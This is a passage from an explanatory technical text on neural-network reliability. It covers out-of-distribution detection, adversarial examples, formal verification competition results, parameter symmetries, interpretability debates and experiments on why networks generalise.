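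Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition by dropping the fixed limit on the number of examples needed. The general task remained impossible, which disproved a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. It can be impossible even for a collection of sources with a VC dimension of 1, although a finite VC dimension guarantees success in ordinary learning.

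The positive results require some structure in the data. Suppose an engineer knows that every novel input is more than a certain distance from every familiar one. The detector can then accept anything within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts a novel input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as the examples fill in the familiar region. If the engineer also knows a limit on the size of that region, they can work out in advance how many examples are enough.

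Pixel-by-pixel distances don't work well for photographs, so practical detectors often measure distance between a network's activations. The necessary gap then exists only if the network represents what makes the new object different. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors do reasonably well on benchmarks because the familiar and novel data there are well separated. Fang and colleagues likewise find that detection can be learned for images with clearly different subjects and styles, and they advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere.

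A small experiment supports this. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025, *Calibrated and uncertain?*) tested six methods of estimating uncertainty on three artificial datasets with known true probabilities. All six were reasonably accurate on familiar data, but none of the four based on deep learning consistently became more uncertain on points far from the training data.

### Small changes that alter the answer

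A model can also make a mistake on an input that is almost identical to a familiar one. AlexNet, for example, labelled a slightly altered image of a school bus "ostrich". Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to such adversarial examples in 2013.

A simplified classifier shows how a change too small to see can have a large effect. Suppose it multiplies each of the 150,528 numbers in a photograph by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and answers "bus" if the total is positive. Each number runs from 0 to 1, and the smallest step an ordinary image file can record is 1/255. An attacker who moves every number one step in the direction that lowers the total reduces it by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. Moving every number one step in a random direction typically changes the total by only about 0.015, because most of the changes cancel. A tester who adds random noise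 to photographs could therefore conclude that the classifier is very stable.

Real networks are more complicated than simple sums, but attackers can still find the right direction by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels instead of the parameters. In projected gradient descent, the attacker changes all the pixel values slightly in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any value that is too far from the original, and repeats.

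A failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 60 test problems, some of which had counterexamples that the designers had deliberately made hard to find. A simple tool that searched by projected gradient descent found no counterexamples, while the competition's winning tool found 45.

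### Proving that no such change exists

A verification tool takes a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the output. It tries to prove that the condition holds throughout the region or find an input that violates it, and it may run out of time before doing either. It can't try every input because there are too many. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each may stay the same or move one step up or down, the number of versions has 1,466 digits.

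Most verified networks are built from a unit called relu, which replaces a negative number with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Consider a network with two of them,

y = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁)

where x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5. The quickest method is interval arithmetic, which works out the lowest and highest value of each quantity in turn. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first relu gives between 0 and 1. The second does the same, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. This ceiling is correct but too loose to prove the requirement.

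y could reach 2 only if both relus gave 1 at once, which is impossible because their inputs always have opposite signs. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for this because it treats the two relus separately. Splitting the problem into cases does. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second relu gives 0 and y is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, y is x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The true maximum is therefore 1, and the requirement holds.

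One split was enough in this example, but each relu whose input might be positive or negative can double the number of cases. A network with k of these undecided units can need up to 2^k cases, so 300 of them could require about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

The best tools delay splitting by using better bounds. For any z between −1 and 1, relu(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Replacing both relus with this line gives

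y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, which gives the exact ceiling without any splitting. In larger networks the lines usually give a looser ceiling, so the tool splits on one unit, computes new bounds for each half, and splits again only where the bounds are still too loose. A small region of inputs reduces the splitting needed, because many units then have inputs that are always positive or always negative, and those units need no splitting.

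Probably no method can verify every network quickly. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying networks of relus is NP-complete. No efficient general solution is known for any NP-complete problem, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them.

One of the competition's test sets shows why verification is hard by turning logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and a solution is a choice of true and false that satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit relu(c − a − b) gives 1 when this clause fails and 0 otherwise. A network can add up such units to count the failed clauses, and use a few more to detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. Proving that the count never reaches zero then amounts to proving that the puzzle has no solution, so a verifier that was fast on all networks would also be fast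 on all puzzles. But NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and networks that people train for practical use may be easier to verify.

### The size of network that tools can verify

The annual competition measures how much easier they are. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. Thirteen tools competed in 2026. The main track had 3,373 problems, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent. It proved that the requirement held in 1,982 cases and found a violation in 1,182. The runner-up settled 3,108 with a program that its two developers built in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

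The winner's results on six of the test sets, from Ladner and colleagues, show how uneven the progress is:

| Networks | Parameters | Numbers per input | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
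| Image classifiers, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifier, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image classifier, VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winner proved all 18 requirements for VGGNet-16, some of which allowed changes to only a single pixel, but couldn't settle more than a third of the problems for vision transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers, the design behind most language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than relus.

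The 94 per cent isn't the share of ordinary inputs that tools can verify. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer sets leave out images that a basic method could already verify, so the rates on those sets are lower than they would be on random images. Other sets contain very small networks that several tools solve completely.

A better indication comes from six image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen trained to be easy to verify and then checked on 10,000 test images each. One of them labelled 83.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. For 66.0 per cent, the label was both correct and provably unaffected by any change of up to 2/255 to each number in the image. For the same design trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. The ResNet-50 that Göring and colleagues tested labels about 96 per cent of CIFAR-10 correctly, so training networks to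 be easy to verify currently makes them much less accurate. Even with these networks and up to 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 5 per cent of cases.

The tools can be wrong. The organisers counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. Another tool reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the designers had removed most images with known adversarial examples, so the set couldn't expose false proofs. The organisers can confirm a violation by running the network on the input that causes it. Proofs have no equally simple check, and requiring tools to produce proofs that another program can check is still a long-term goal. Rounding is another difficulty, because many tools model the network as using exact arithmetic, while the computer that runs it rounds at every step.

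### Writing down the requirement

Verification is most useful when a few numbers with known meanings describe the situation. The ACAS Xu networks advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, and their five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Engineers can write a requirement as a condition that the advice must meet whenever these quantities fall within given ranges. A proof then covers all of the infinitely many situations in those ranges. When researchers first tried to check such requirements, some checks took days and others never finished. Three tools can now complete all 186 checks within a limit of about two minutes per check. In 47 of them, the network broke the requirement, and the tool supplied a situation in which this happens.

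Such a proof still applies only to a mathematical description of the world. In another set of problems, the task is to prove that a learned controller keeps a small quadrotor stable. The designers of the problems replaced the equations of flight with a small network trained to approximate them. The winner settled all 80 problems, but its stability proofs apply to the approximation rather than to the equations themselves.

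There is no comparable requirement for photographs. To prove that a classifier labels every image that shows a pedestrian as "pedestrian", an engineer would need a mathematical definition of those images in terms of their 150,528 pixel values. Nobody has such a definition, and anyone who did would have little need to train a network, because the definition could be used to identify pedestrians directly.

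Most proofs about images therefore use a substitute requirement, that the network must give the same label to a photograph a person has already labelled and to every image within a small distance of it. The label must be the one the person chose. One test set describes the changes as movements of a camera in a room, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. The National Academies note that such requirements are useful against malicious attacks. But changes in the weather matter more in most applications, and often can't be described as simple changes to pixels.

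A proof of this kind shows that the network gives the same label throughout the region, but not that the label is correct. A person has to supply the correct label for the image at the centre. A network that answered "bus" to everything would pass every such test on photographs of buses. In use, a new photograph has no label, and it is almost never close enough to a labelled one for an existing proof to cover it. A tool could prove that the network's answer to the new photograph is stable, but that answer might still be wrong.

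Some researchers use a second network to describe more realistic changes. In one set of problems, a generative network produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the tool has to prove that a classifier reads all of them correctly. The winner settled all 72 problems, proving 64. In another set, a network generates pictures of a car at a chosen distance, and the tool has to prove that another network estimates that distance correctly. These proofs come closer to conditions an engineer cares about, but they cover only the images that the generating network can produce. If that network hasn't learned to draw cars in fog, the proof doesn't apply to them. Checking that the generator covers real conditions raises the original difficulty again.

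Language raises the same problem. The National Academies judged in 2025 that existing methods can't feasibly scale to give meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The competition's language problems involve much smaller networks. In one, a network of about 4,000 parameters has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers. The designers reworded each question in several ways, converted all the versions and drew the smallest box that contained the results. The tool then had to prove that the small network answers correctly everywhere in the box. Across this set and a similar one about medical questions, the winner proved 418 of the 1,080 requirements and refuted the other 662. A refutation may rely on a point in the box that corresponds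 to no real sentence. A proof covers only the wordings inside the box, and the language model may place a user's wording outside it.

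## Why a single weight has no fixed meaning

Verification tools compute with every weight in a network without interpreting them. An engineer who could interpret the weights might find a model's gaps by reading them. One obstacle is that many different sets of weights produce exactly the same outputs, so part of each weight's value is arbitrary. A more serious obstacle is that networks usually spread each piece of knowledge over many weights.

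### Different weights, same outputs

A parameter symmetry is a change to the parameters that leaves every output of the model the same. A single relu unit, with an incoming weight w and an outgoing weight v, already has one:

y = v · relu(w · x)

The network v · relu(w · x) turns an input of 5 into 3 · relu(10) = 30 when w = 2 and v = 3. It also gives 30 when w = 6 and v = 1, or when w = 1 and v = 6. The three settings agree on every other input too, because multiplying w by a positive number multiplies the relu's output by the same number, and dividing v by that number cancels the change. If the weight of 0.0173 in the earlier image classifier leads into a relu, an engineer could change it to 1.73 without changing any label, by multiplying the unit's bias and all its incoming weights by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100.

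The product of the two weights stays at 6 in all three settings, and w stays positive. If the unit has several inputs, the ratios between its incoming weights don't change either. Other kinds of unit have different symmetries, which *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys. For example, some networks replace relu with tanh, an S-shaped curve. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a tanh unit has no effect on the network's output, but rescaling them does. Unlike rescaling a relu unit, this symmetry changes the signs of weights but not their sizes.

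The order of the units is also arbitrary. A layer of 1,000 hidden units can be arranged in about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ ways, all of which give the same outputs if each unit keeps its own weights. Comparing two networks weight by weight is therefore risky. Suppose network A computes relu(x) − relu(−x), which equals x for every input, and network B has the same two units in the opposite order. Both networks give the same outputs, but averaging their weights position by position gives zero every time, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

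Transformers have further symmetries because of attention, the operation that lets them combine information from different tokens. An attention head multiplies one token's activations, x, by a query matrix and another token's activations, y, by a key matrix. It then combines the two results into a score for how much the first token should draw on the second:

score = x W_Q W_Kᵀ yᵀ

For any invertible matrix M, replacing W_Q with W_Q M and W_K with W_K (M⁻¹)ᵀ leaves every score unchanged, because the middle of the formula becomes W_Q M M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ and M cancels with its inverse. The head's value and output matrices, which determine what information it passes on, can absorb an invertible matrix in the same way. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) points out that only the product of these two matrices can be identified from the attention output. The smallest version of GPT-2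 has 144 heads that each work with 64 numbers, so each M has 4,096 entries. Two such matrices per head make about 1.2 million freely adjustable numbers, or about 1 per cent of the model's 124 million parameters.

Many newer models have less freedom of this kind because they use rotary position encoding, which rotates the queries and keys, two numbers at a time, by an angle that depends on the token's position. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) show in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that these rotations come between M and its inverse, so the two cancel only if M just rotates and rescales the same pairs of numbers. For a head that works with 128 numbers, this reduces the free entries in M from 16,384 to 128. The freedom in the value and output matrices is not reduced, and the method in *GaugeQuant* (2026) uses it to search among equivalent sets of weights for ones less affected by rounding.

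### Recovering weights from outputs

Symmetries can alter every weight in a network, but they account for few of its degrees of freedom. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) covers fully connected ReLU networks with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer. It proves that the maximum number of independent ways in which small parameter changes can alter such a network's function equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. One is subtracted for each hidden unit because the unit can be rescaled without changing the function. A network with 784 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and 10 outputs has 795,010 parameters, so its function can vary in up to 794,010 independent ways.

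An observer can sometimes work out the weights from inputs and outputs alone. The function y = 3 · relu(2x − 4) is zero until x reaches 2 and then rises with a slope of 6. Finding the kink and measuring the slope determines everything about the unit except its scale, since 6 · relu(x − 2) is the same function.

Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, extended this idea to networks with several layers. With many inputs, each first-layer unit switches on along a flat surface in the space of inputs. A deeper unit's surface bends wherever it crosses an earlier unit's surface. Their algorithm searches along random lines for points where the output's slope changes, then fits a surface around each point. It calculates the first-layer weights from the surfaces that don't bend, and the weight between two units from the size of the bend where their surfaces cross.

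In experiments, the method recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers, some of them trained on MNIST digits, and most of the second layer of two-layer networks. These networks were small, with 10 units in most layers, and adding a little noise to the outputs would make the method fail. The proof also requires the surfaces of connected units to cross, which doesn't always happen.

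Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, proved that for some networks, reordering neurons and rescaling their weights are the only ways to change the weights without changing the function. They considered designs with one output whose layers never get wider from input to output. For each such design, they constructed a network and showed that almost any other network of the same design that computes the same function must have the same weights, apart from order and scale. They did not prove that this holds for trained networks.

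Many networks also have hidden symmetries, and *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) describes several ways they arise. A relu never outputs a negative number, so a unit in the second layer never switches on if its incoming weights and constant term are all negative. Small changes to its weights then have no effect, and the same is true of the weight between two units that are never active together. The paper's experiments on randomly initialised networks suggest that the chance of having hidden symmetries approaches one as networks get deeper, and zero as the input and layers get wider. Training could change these probabilities.

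Deleting useless units doesn't always remove the extra freedom in a network's parameters. Grillo and Montúfar found networks in which every unit is necessary but some parameters can still vary without affecting the output. In *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) constructed networks whose weights would be identifiable if each pair of neighbouring layers were considered separately, but can't be identified from the outputs of the whole network.

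For an engineer trying to understand a model, symmetry is a smaller problem than working out what the weights do. Two networks related by a symmetry succeed and fail on exactly the same inputs, so it makes no practical difference which one a company uses. Even if only one set of weights could produce the model's outputs, engineers would still have to work out what those weights do.

### Knowledge spread over many units

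The easiest network to interpret would have one unit for each thing it represents. Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart described the alternative, distributed representation, in a 1986 book chapter. In this scheme, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Ten on-off units can represent ten things if each thing has its own unit, but they have 1,024 possible patterns. Similar things can also have similar patterns, so that what the network learns about one carries over to the others.

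When a network represents a concept across several units, the weight from one of them can't be interpreted by itself. Suppose two units have activations of 1 and 1 when a photograph shows a dog, and 1 and −1 when it shows a cat. A "dog" output that gives each unit a weight of 0.5 is then 1 for dogs and 0 for cats. Someone who looked only at the first unit's weight might conclude that the unit detects dogs, but it is equally active for cats. The output distinguishes dogs from cats only because the second unit's contribution adds to the first's for dogs and cancels it for cats.

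If the sum of two units' activations indicates a dog and their difference a cat, a reader has to know these combinations to interpret the units. Rescaling or reordering the units doesn't help. The combinations are easy to discover with two units, but a real network has thousands. It may also store more features than it has units by letting the features' activation patterns overlap, which researchers call superposition.

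Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, developed this idea into a theory of how neural networks relate to rules and symbols. (Connectionism is the study of the mind through neural-network models.) Where a traditional program has one symbol, a network has the activities of many units, which Smolensky called subsymbols. The weights serve as the program and operate on these activities by arithmetic. A rule that seems to govern the network's behaviour is only an approximate description of what many units do together. In *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987), a commentary on Smolensky's article, John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, found the idea of a subsymbolic level plausible enough to explore.

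Smolensky also listed the advantages of writing knowledge down as rules. Many people have access to it, different people can check whether a conclusion follows, and a beginner can apply it with little experience of the subject. A safety engineer loses much the same advantages when a set of weights replaces a written specification.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn objected in 1988 that connectionist models leave out the structure of thought. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". A symbolic system explains this because the two sentences have the same parts and follow the same rules. But a network that only activates units for John, Mary and loving can't represent who loves whom. Adding a unit for "John as the lover" solves the problem for one sentence, but nothing then connects that unit to the one for "John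 as the beloved". Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a symbolic system, but argued that the symbols would then explain its behaviour.

Smolensky later replied with a method that combines the pattern for each word with a pattern for its role and adds up the results. The parts can be recovered from the sum even though no single unit stands for any of them. Modern language models handle sentences like these without difficulty, so a network evidently doesn't need built-in symbols, but this doesn't show whether training produces something equivalent to them inside the network.

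The objection still matters for testing. If a program applies one rule to every pair of names, an engineer who has checked the rule can expect it to work for names nobody has tried. With a network, the engineer needs evidence that the same computation handles every pair. Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that networks capture real regularities, but that their internal variables often fail to match the natural variables of the subject, and that their competence is often divided among fragments that are each reliable only locally. Freeborn presents this as a hypothesis and develops it through fairly simple cases from areas such as geometry, algebra and games.

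### Why training doesn't produce readable parts

Training lowers the loss, which depends on the parameters only through the network's outputs. If a network with one unit for dogs and another for cats produces the same outputs as the network above that mixes them, the two have the same loss. Smolensky noted that hidden units represent neither the input nor the output, so training never directly specifies what their values should be.

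The final weights also depend on where training started. Suppose that the target output of v · relu(w · x) is 6x for positive x, and that training takes very small steps. Each step changes w by an amount proportional to v, and v by an amount proportional to w, so w² − v² stays constant. If both weights start at 1, they both end at about 2.45. If w starts at 2.29 and v at 0.5, they end at about 3 and 2. Both results fit the data perfectly. Gegenfurtner and colleagues show that some, but not all, of the local symmetries in deeper networks also create conserved quantities.

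Designers can add other terms to the loss, commonly a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 13 for weights of 3 and 2 but about 12 when both are 2.45, so with a slight penalty, training would bring the weights close to 2.45 from either starting point. This settles the scale, but researchers still would not know what the unit represents. Designers can also penalise the number of active units or connections, which may make a network easier to study. Rewarding readability directly would require a mathematical definition of it, and Simon and colleagues list even formally defining the features that networks learn as an open problem in the field.

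### Simple models can be ambiguous too

A linear model may also have coefficients without a fixed meaning. In the earlier model of students' grades, each extra point in Portuguese added 0.77 of a point to the predicted mathematics grade. If the dataset contained the Portuguese grade twice, in two identical columns, the data would determine only the sum of the two coefficients, w₁ + w₂ = 0.77. The coefficients could be 0.77 and 0, or 2 and −1.23, and the negative one would wrongly suggest that students with higher Portuguese grades tend to get lower mathematics grades. Two real measurements are rarely identical, but if they are strongly correlated, a slightly different sample of students can give very different coefficients.

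For someone relying on the model, this ambiguity is more dangerous than a parameter symmetry. A symmetry preserves the output for every input, whereas the two pairs of coefficients give the same predictions only while the columns agree. If a clerk enters the first grade one point too high, one model raises its prediction by 0.77 and the other by 2. Neural networks can have the same problem. Zhao and colleagues distinguish true symmetries from changes that preserve a network's results only on certain data, or only on average over one source of data. Networks related by such a change may perform differently on other data.

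Even without duplicate columns, several models may fit equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. His example was a linear model that uses five out of 30 variables. There are 142,506 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting models may fit almost as well as the best one while using different variables. A readable coefficient therefore describes a variable's role in one good model, and another good model might leave that variable out.

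The computer scientist Zachary Lipton argued in 2016 that a coefficient depends on which other inputs the model includes. For example, vaccination may appear to raise the risk of flu if the model leaves out age and illness, because vulnerable people are more likely to get vaccinated. Once the model includes age and illness, vaccination may appear to lower the risk. Lipton also argued that a model's size matters as much as its form, since a person may find a very long list of rules or a very deep decision tree harder to follow than a small neural network.

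However, the individual predictions of a large symbolic model are still easier to check than those of a large neural network. A decision tree that asks up to 20 yes-or-no questions per input can have more than a million endpoints, too many for anyone to read. But each prediction uses at most 20 questions, and a person can check those. A single prediction by a large neural network may involve millions of weights.

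### The case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain unreadable ones afterwards. An explanation simpler than the model must disagree with it on some inputs, since otherwise it could replace the model. The user may not know which ones. Rudin also concluded from the Rashomon effect that if many different models are about equally accurate, at least one of them may well be simple.

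Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that some US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. A short list of rules with similar accuracy predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. A defendant can check whether the court has the right age and record, and anyone can see that the rules don't include how serious the offences were. The rules may still be unfair or often wrong, but people can identify their faults and dispute them.

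This example works because someone had already recorded facts such as age and earlier offences, which raw photographs don't come with. A linear classifier for photographs of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coefficients for each label. Each has an exact meaning, such as how much the score for "dog" rises when one pixel becomes slightly redder. But that pixel may show fur in one photograph and grass in the next, so knowing the coefficient is of little use.

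Text is a less extreme case, because words have meanings of their own. A model that adds up a score for each word is easy to understand, and for some tasks it works well. But a single score for "bad" can't be right in both "bad" and "not bad", and a model that ignores word order can't tell "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". Adding scores for pairs and longer strings of words helps, but the list soon becomes too long to read.

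For images, Rudin proposes making part of a network's reasoning visible. One such network identifies birds by comparing parts of a new photograph with parts of its training photographs, then adding up the similarities to score each species. A user can see that it matched the bird's head to the head of a known species, and can object if it matched the background instead. But an ordinary neural network still computes the similarities, and its weights are no easier to interpret than any other network's. The user still can't tell from the weights whether the network will match the next bird correctly, and has to inspect the match after it is made.

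## Training experiments: what theory predicts and what it misses

Researchers who can't interpret a network's weights can still experiment on how it learns. Training is easy to repeat, so they can change the labels, the design or only the random starting values, train again, and compare the result with a theory's prediction. These experiments have ruled out several explanations of why networks generalise. They have also revealed a few regularities reliable enough for developers to use when planning large training runs, but these describe a model's average error, not which inputs it will get wrong.

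### Networks that learn random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, once with the correct labels and once with every label replaced by a random one. They kept the images, network design and training settings the same. One network, a small version of the Inception design, had about 1.65 million parameters and was trained on 50,000 images. With correct labels, it classified all the training images and 85.75 per cent of the test images correctly. With random labels, it still matched every training label but classified only 9.78 per cent of the test images correctly, about what guessing among ten classes would give.

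Nothing connects a photograph to a random label, so the network must have memorised the pairs. Training took longer, but only by a small factor. The networks also reached zero training error when the researchers replaced the photographs with random noise. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, the full-sized Inception network fitted 95.20 per cent of about a million random labels, even though the researchers had not adjusted the training settings for the task.

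The size of the network, its design, the images and the training procedure can't explain generalisation on their own. They were the same in both CIFAR-10 runs, yet the gap between training error and test error was about 14 percentage points in one and 90 in the other. A bound computed only from these factors has to allow for the 90-point gap, so it can't explain the 14-point one. Bounds based on the VC dimension have this problem. Uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the trained model, has it too because it ignores the labels.

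Memorising doesn't require an unusual network. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer of relus can fit any labels for n inputs of d numbers each, using only 2n + d parameters. The first d parameters combine the numbers in each input so that every input gets its own position, z, on a line. Suppose that three inputs land at 1, 2 and 3, and that the wanted outputs are 5, 0 and 7. Then

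y = 5 · relu(z) − 10 · relu(z − 1) + 12 · relu(z − 2)

fits all three. Only the first relu is active at z = 1, so its weight must be 5. The second becomes active after that and brings the output down to 0 at z = 2, and the third brings it up to 7 at z = 3. Each further input needs one more relu, with one number for where it switches on and one for its outgoing weight. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, 103,072 parameters are enough.

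Designers often discourage memorising during training by penalising large weights or randomly cropping the images. These methods help a little. Using both raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent. But the network generalised fairly well without them, and it could still fit random labels with the weight penalty, though AlexNet could not. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the test error rose steadily with the share randomised. The networks were evidently learning the real pattern while memorising the randomised labels.

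### A preference for simple functions

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that none of this requires a new theory. A model that can fit noise may still find the pattern in data that have one, if training favours simpler functions among those that fit. Wilson calls this preference a soft inductive bias, "soft" because it rules out no functions.

The standard illustration is a curve built from powers of x up to the 150th, with a penalty that grows with the power:

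loss = misfit to the data + w₀² + γw₁² + γ²w₂² + … (γ greater than 1)

If the data lie on a straight line, the good fit with the lowest penalty is a straight line, because higher powers add to the penalty without improving the fit. If the data are pure noise, the curve bends as much as it must to pass through every point. The polynomial therefore behaves as Zhang's networks did, though polynomials aren't considered mysterious. Wilson also repeats the CIFAR-10 experiment with partly random labels using a Gaussian process, an older statistical method, and gets the same steady decline.

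The compression bounds described earlier are consistent with these findings, because a network that has memorised random labels has no short description and so gets no useful guarantee. For a CIFAR-10 network with millions of parameters, Wilson cites a guaranteed error of at most 16.6 per cent. Larger networks often compress into smaller files than small ones, which would help explain why adding parameters tends to reduce test error.

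The source of this preference is less clear. Wilson suggests that, among all the parameter settings that fit the data, those computing simple functions take up far more of the parameter space, so almost any search will find one. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues tested this in 2022 by guessing parameters at random until a guess fitted the training data, using problems small enough for that to work. The resulting networks generalised about as well as ones trained by gradient descent, so gradient descent can't be the only source of the preference.

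Wilson acknowledges that researchers still don't know why larger models favour compressible solutions more strongly, or why neural networks are so efficient at learning which inputs to treat as similar. A limitation that matters more to an engineer is that the bound depends on the file size of an already trained network, so it explains a good result but can't be used to predict which design will produce one.

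In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) raise a philosophical objection to explanations of this type. Classical theory proves that a small enough class of models will generalise, which gives a reason to choose simple classes. They point out that the newer explanations appeal instead to properties of individual models, such as small weights or a short description, and call these simplicity. They argue that no theorem connects those properties to generalisation, and that calling them simplicity hides a substantial assumption.

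The objection still applies to compressed file size, even though the bound derived earlier connects a model's description length to its error. The bound holds for any code fixed before anyone sees the data, including one that gives the shortest description to a bizarre network. It therefore can't explain why networks that fit real photographs have short descriptions in an ordinary file format. That depends on the photographs and the training, and the evidence for it so far is experimental.

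### Testing the proposed measures

If simplicity explains generalisation, there should be a way to measure how simple a trained network is, and networks that are simpler by that measure should have lower test error. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 of the measures theorists have proposed. They chose three values for each of seven hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate or the number of layers) and trained a CIFAR-10 network for each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. They stopped training each network when its training loss reached about 0.01. Most of the networks were then right on more than 99 per cent of the training images, but their test errors varied widely. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

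For every pair of networks, they checked whether a measure put the two in the same order as their generalisation gaps (test error minus training error). The rank correlation is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so it is 1 for a perfect measure and 0 for guessing.

| Measure | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of each weight | 0.48 | 74% |
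| Path norm | 0.37 | 69% |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | 41% |
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | 23% |

The spectral bound comes from a theorem and multiplies the most that each layer can stretch its input. Networks with a higher value should generalise worse, but they usually generalised better. The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each route from input to output and adds the results. For comparison, a forecaster who estimated every gap with random errors of about two percentage points would score 0.71.

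Sharpness measures how small a change to the weights can make the network start making mistakes on its training images. The change has to be proportional to each weight because of the rescaling symmetry. In the earlier example, v · relu(w · x), the settings w = 2, v = 3 and w = 6, v = 1 give the same function. Adding 0.1 to v changes the output at x = 5 by 1 in the first case and by 3 in the second, so adding a fixed amount can make identical functions appear to differ in sharpness. Raising v by 10 per cent changes the output from 30 to 33 in both cases.

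A measure can get a high overall score mainly by tracking one hyperparameter. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that reflected only the number of layers, and was otherwise random, would score 0.36. They therefore also compared networks that differed in only one hyperparameter and averaged the results. The layer-based measure dropped to 0.11, while scaled sharpness stayed at 0.52.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) objected to the averaging. They argued that a theory is only as strong as its weakest part, which an average hides. They compared 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments and looked for the kind of change to the training set-up on which each measure did worst. Every measure had at least one kind of change for which it predicted the wrong direction every time.

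Most measures predicted well when the amount of training data changed. Measures based on the size of the weights did best when the learning rate changed. All of them predicted poorly when width or depth changed, though some PAC-Bayes measures worked well across many of the conditions. This pattern is useful to theorists trying to find out what the measures leave out. An engineer choosing between a wide network and a deep one would do better to train both and compare them on held-out data.

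### Equal scores, different behaviour

Held-out data also have a weakness. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained the same ResNet-50 network on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed that determines its starting weights. They then gave all 50 networks the ordinary test and several stress tests. Most of the stress tests used distorted copies of the test images, but one used ObjectNet, a separate collection that shows familiar kinds of object in unusual positions and settings.

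| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
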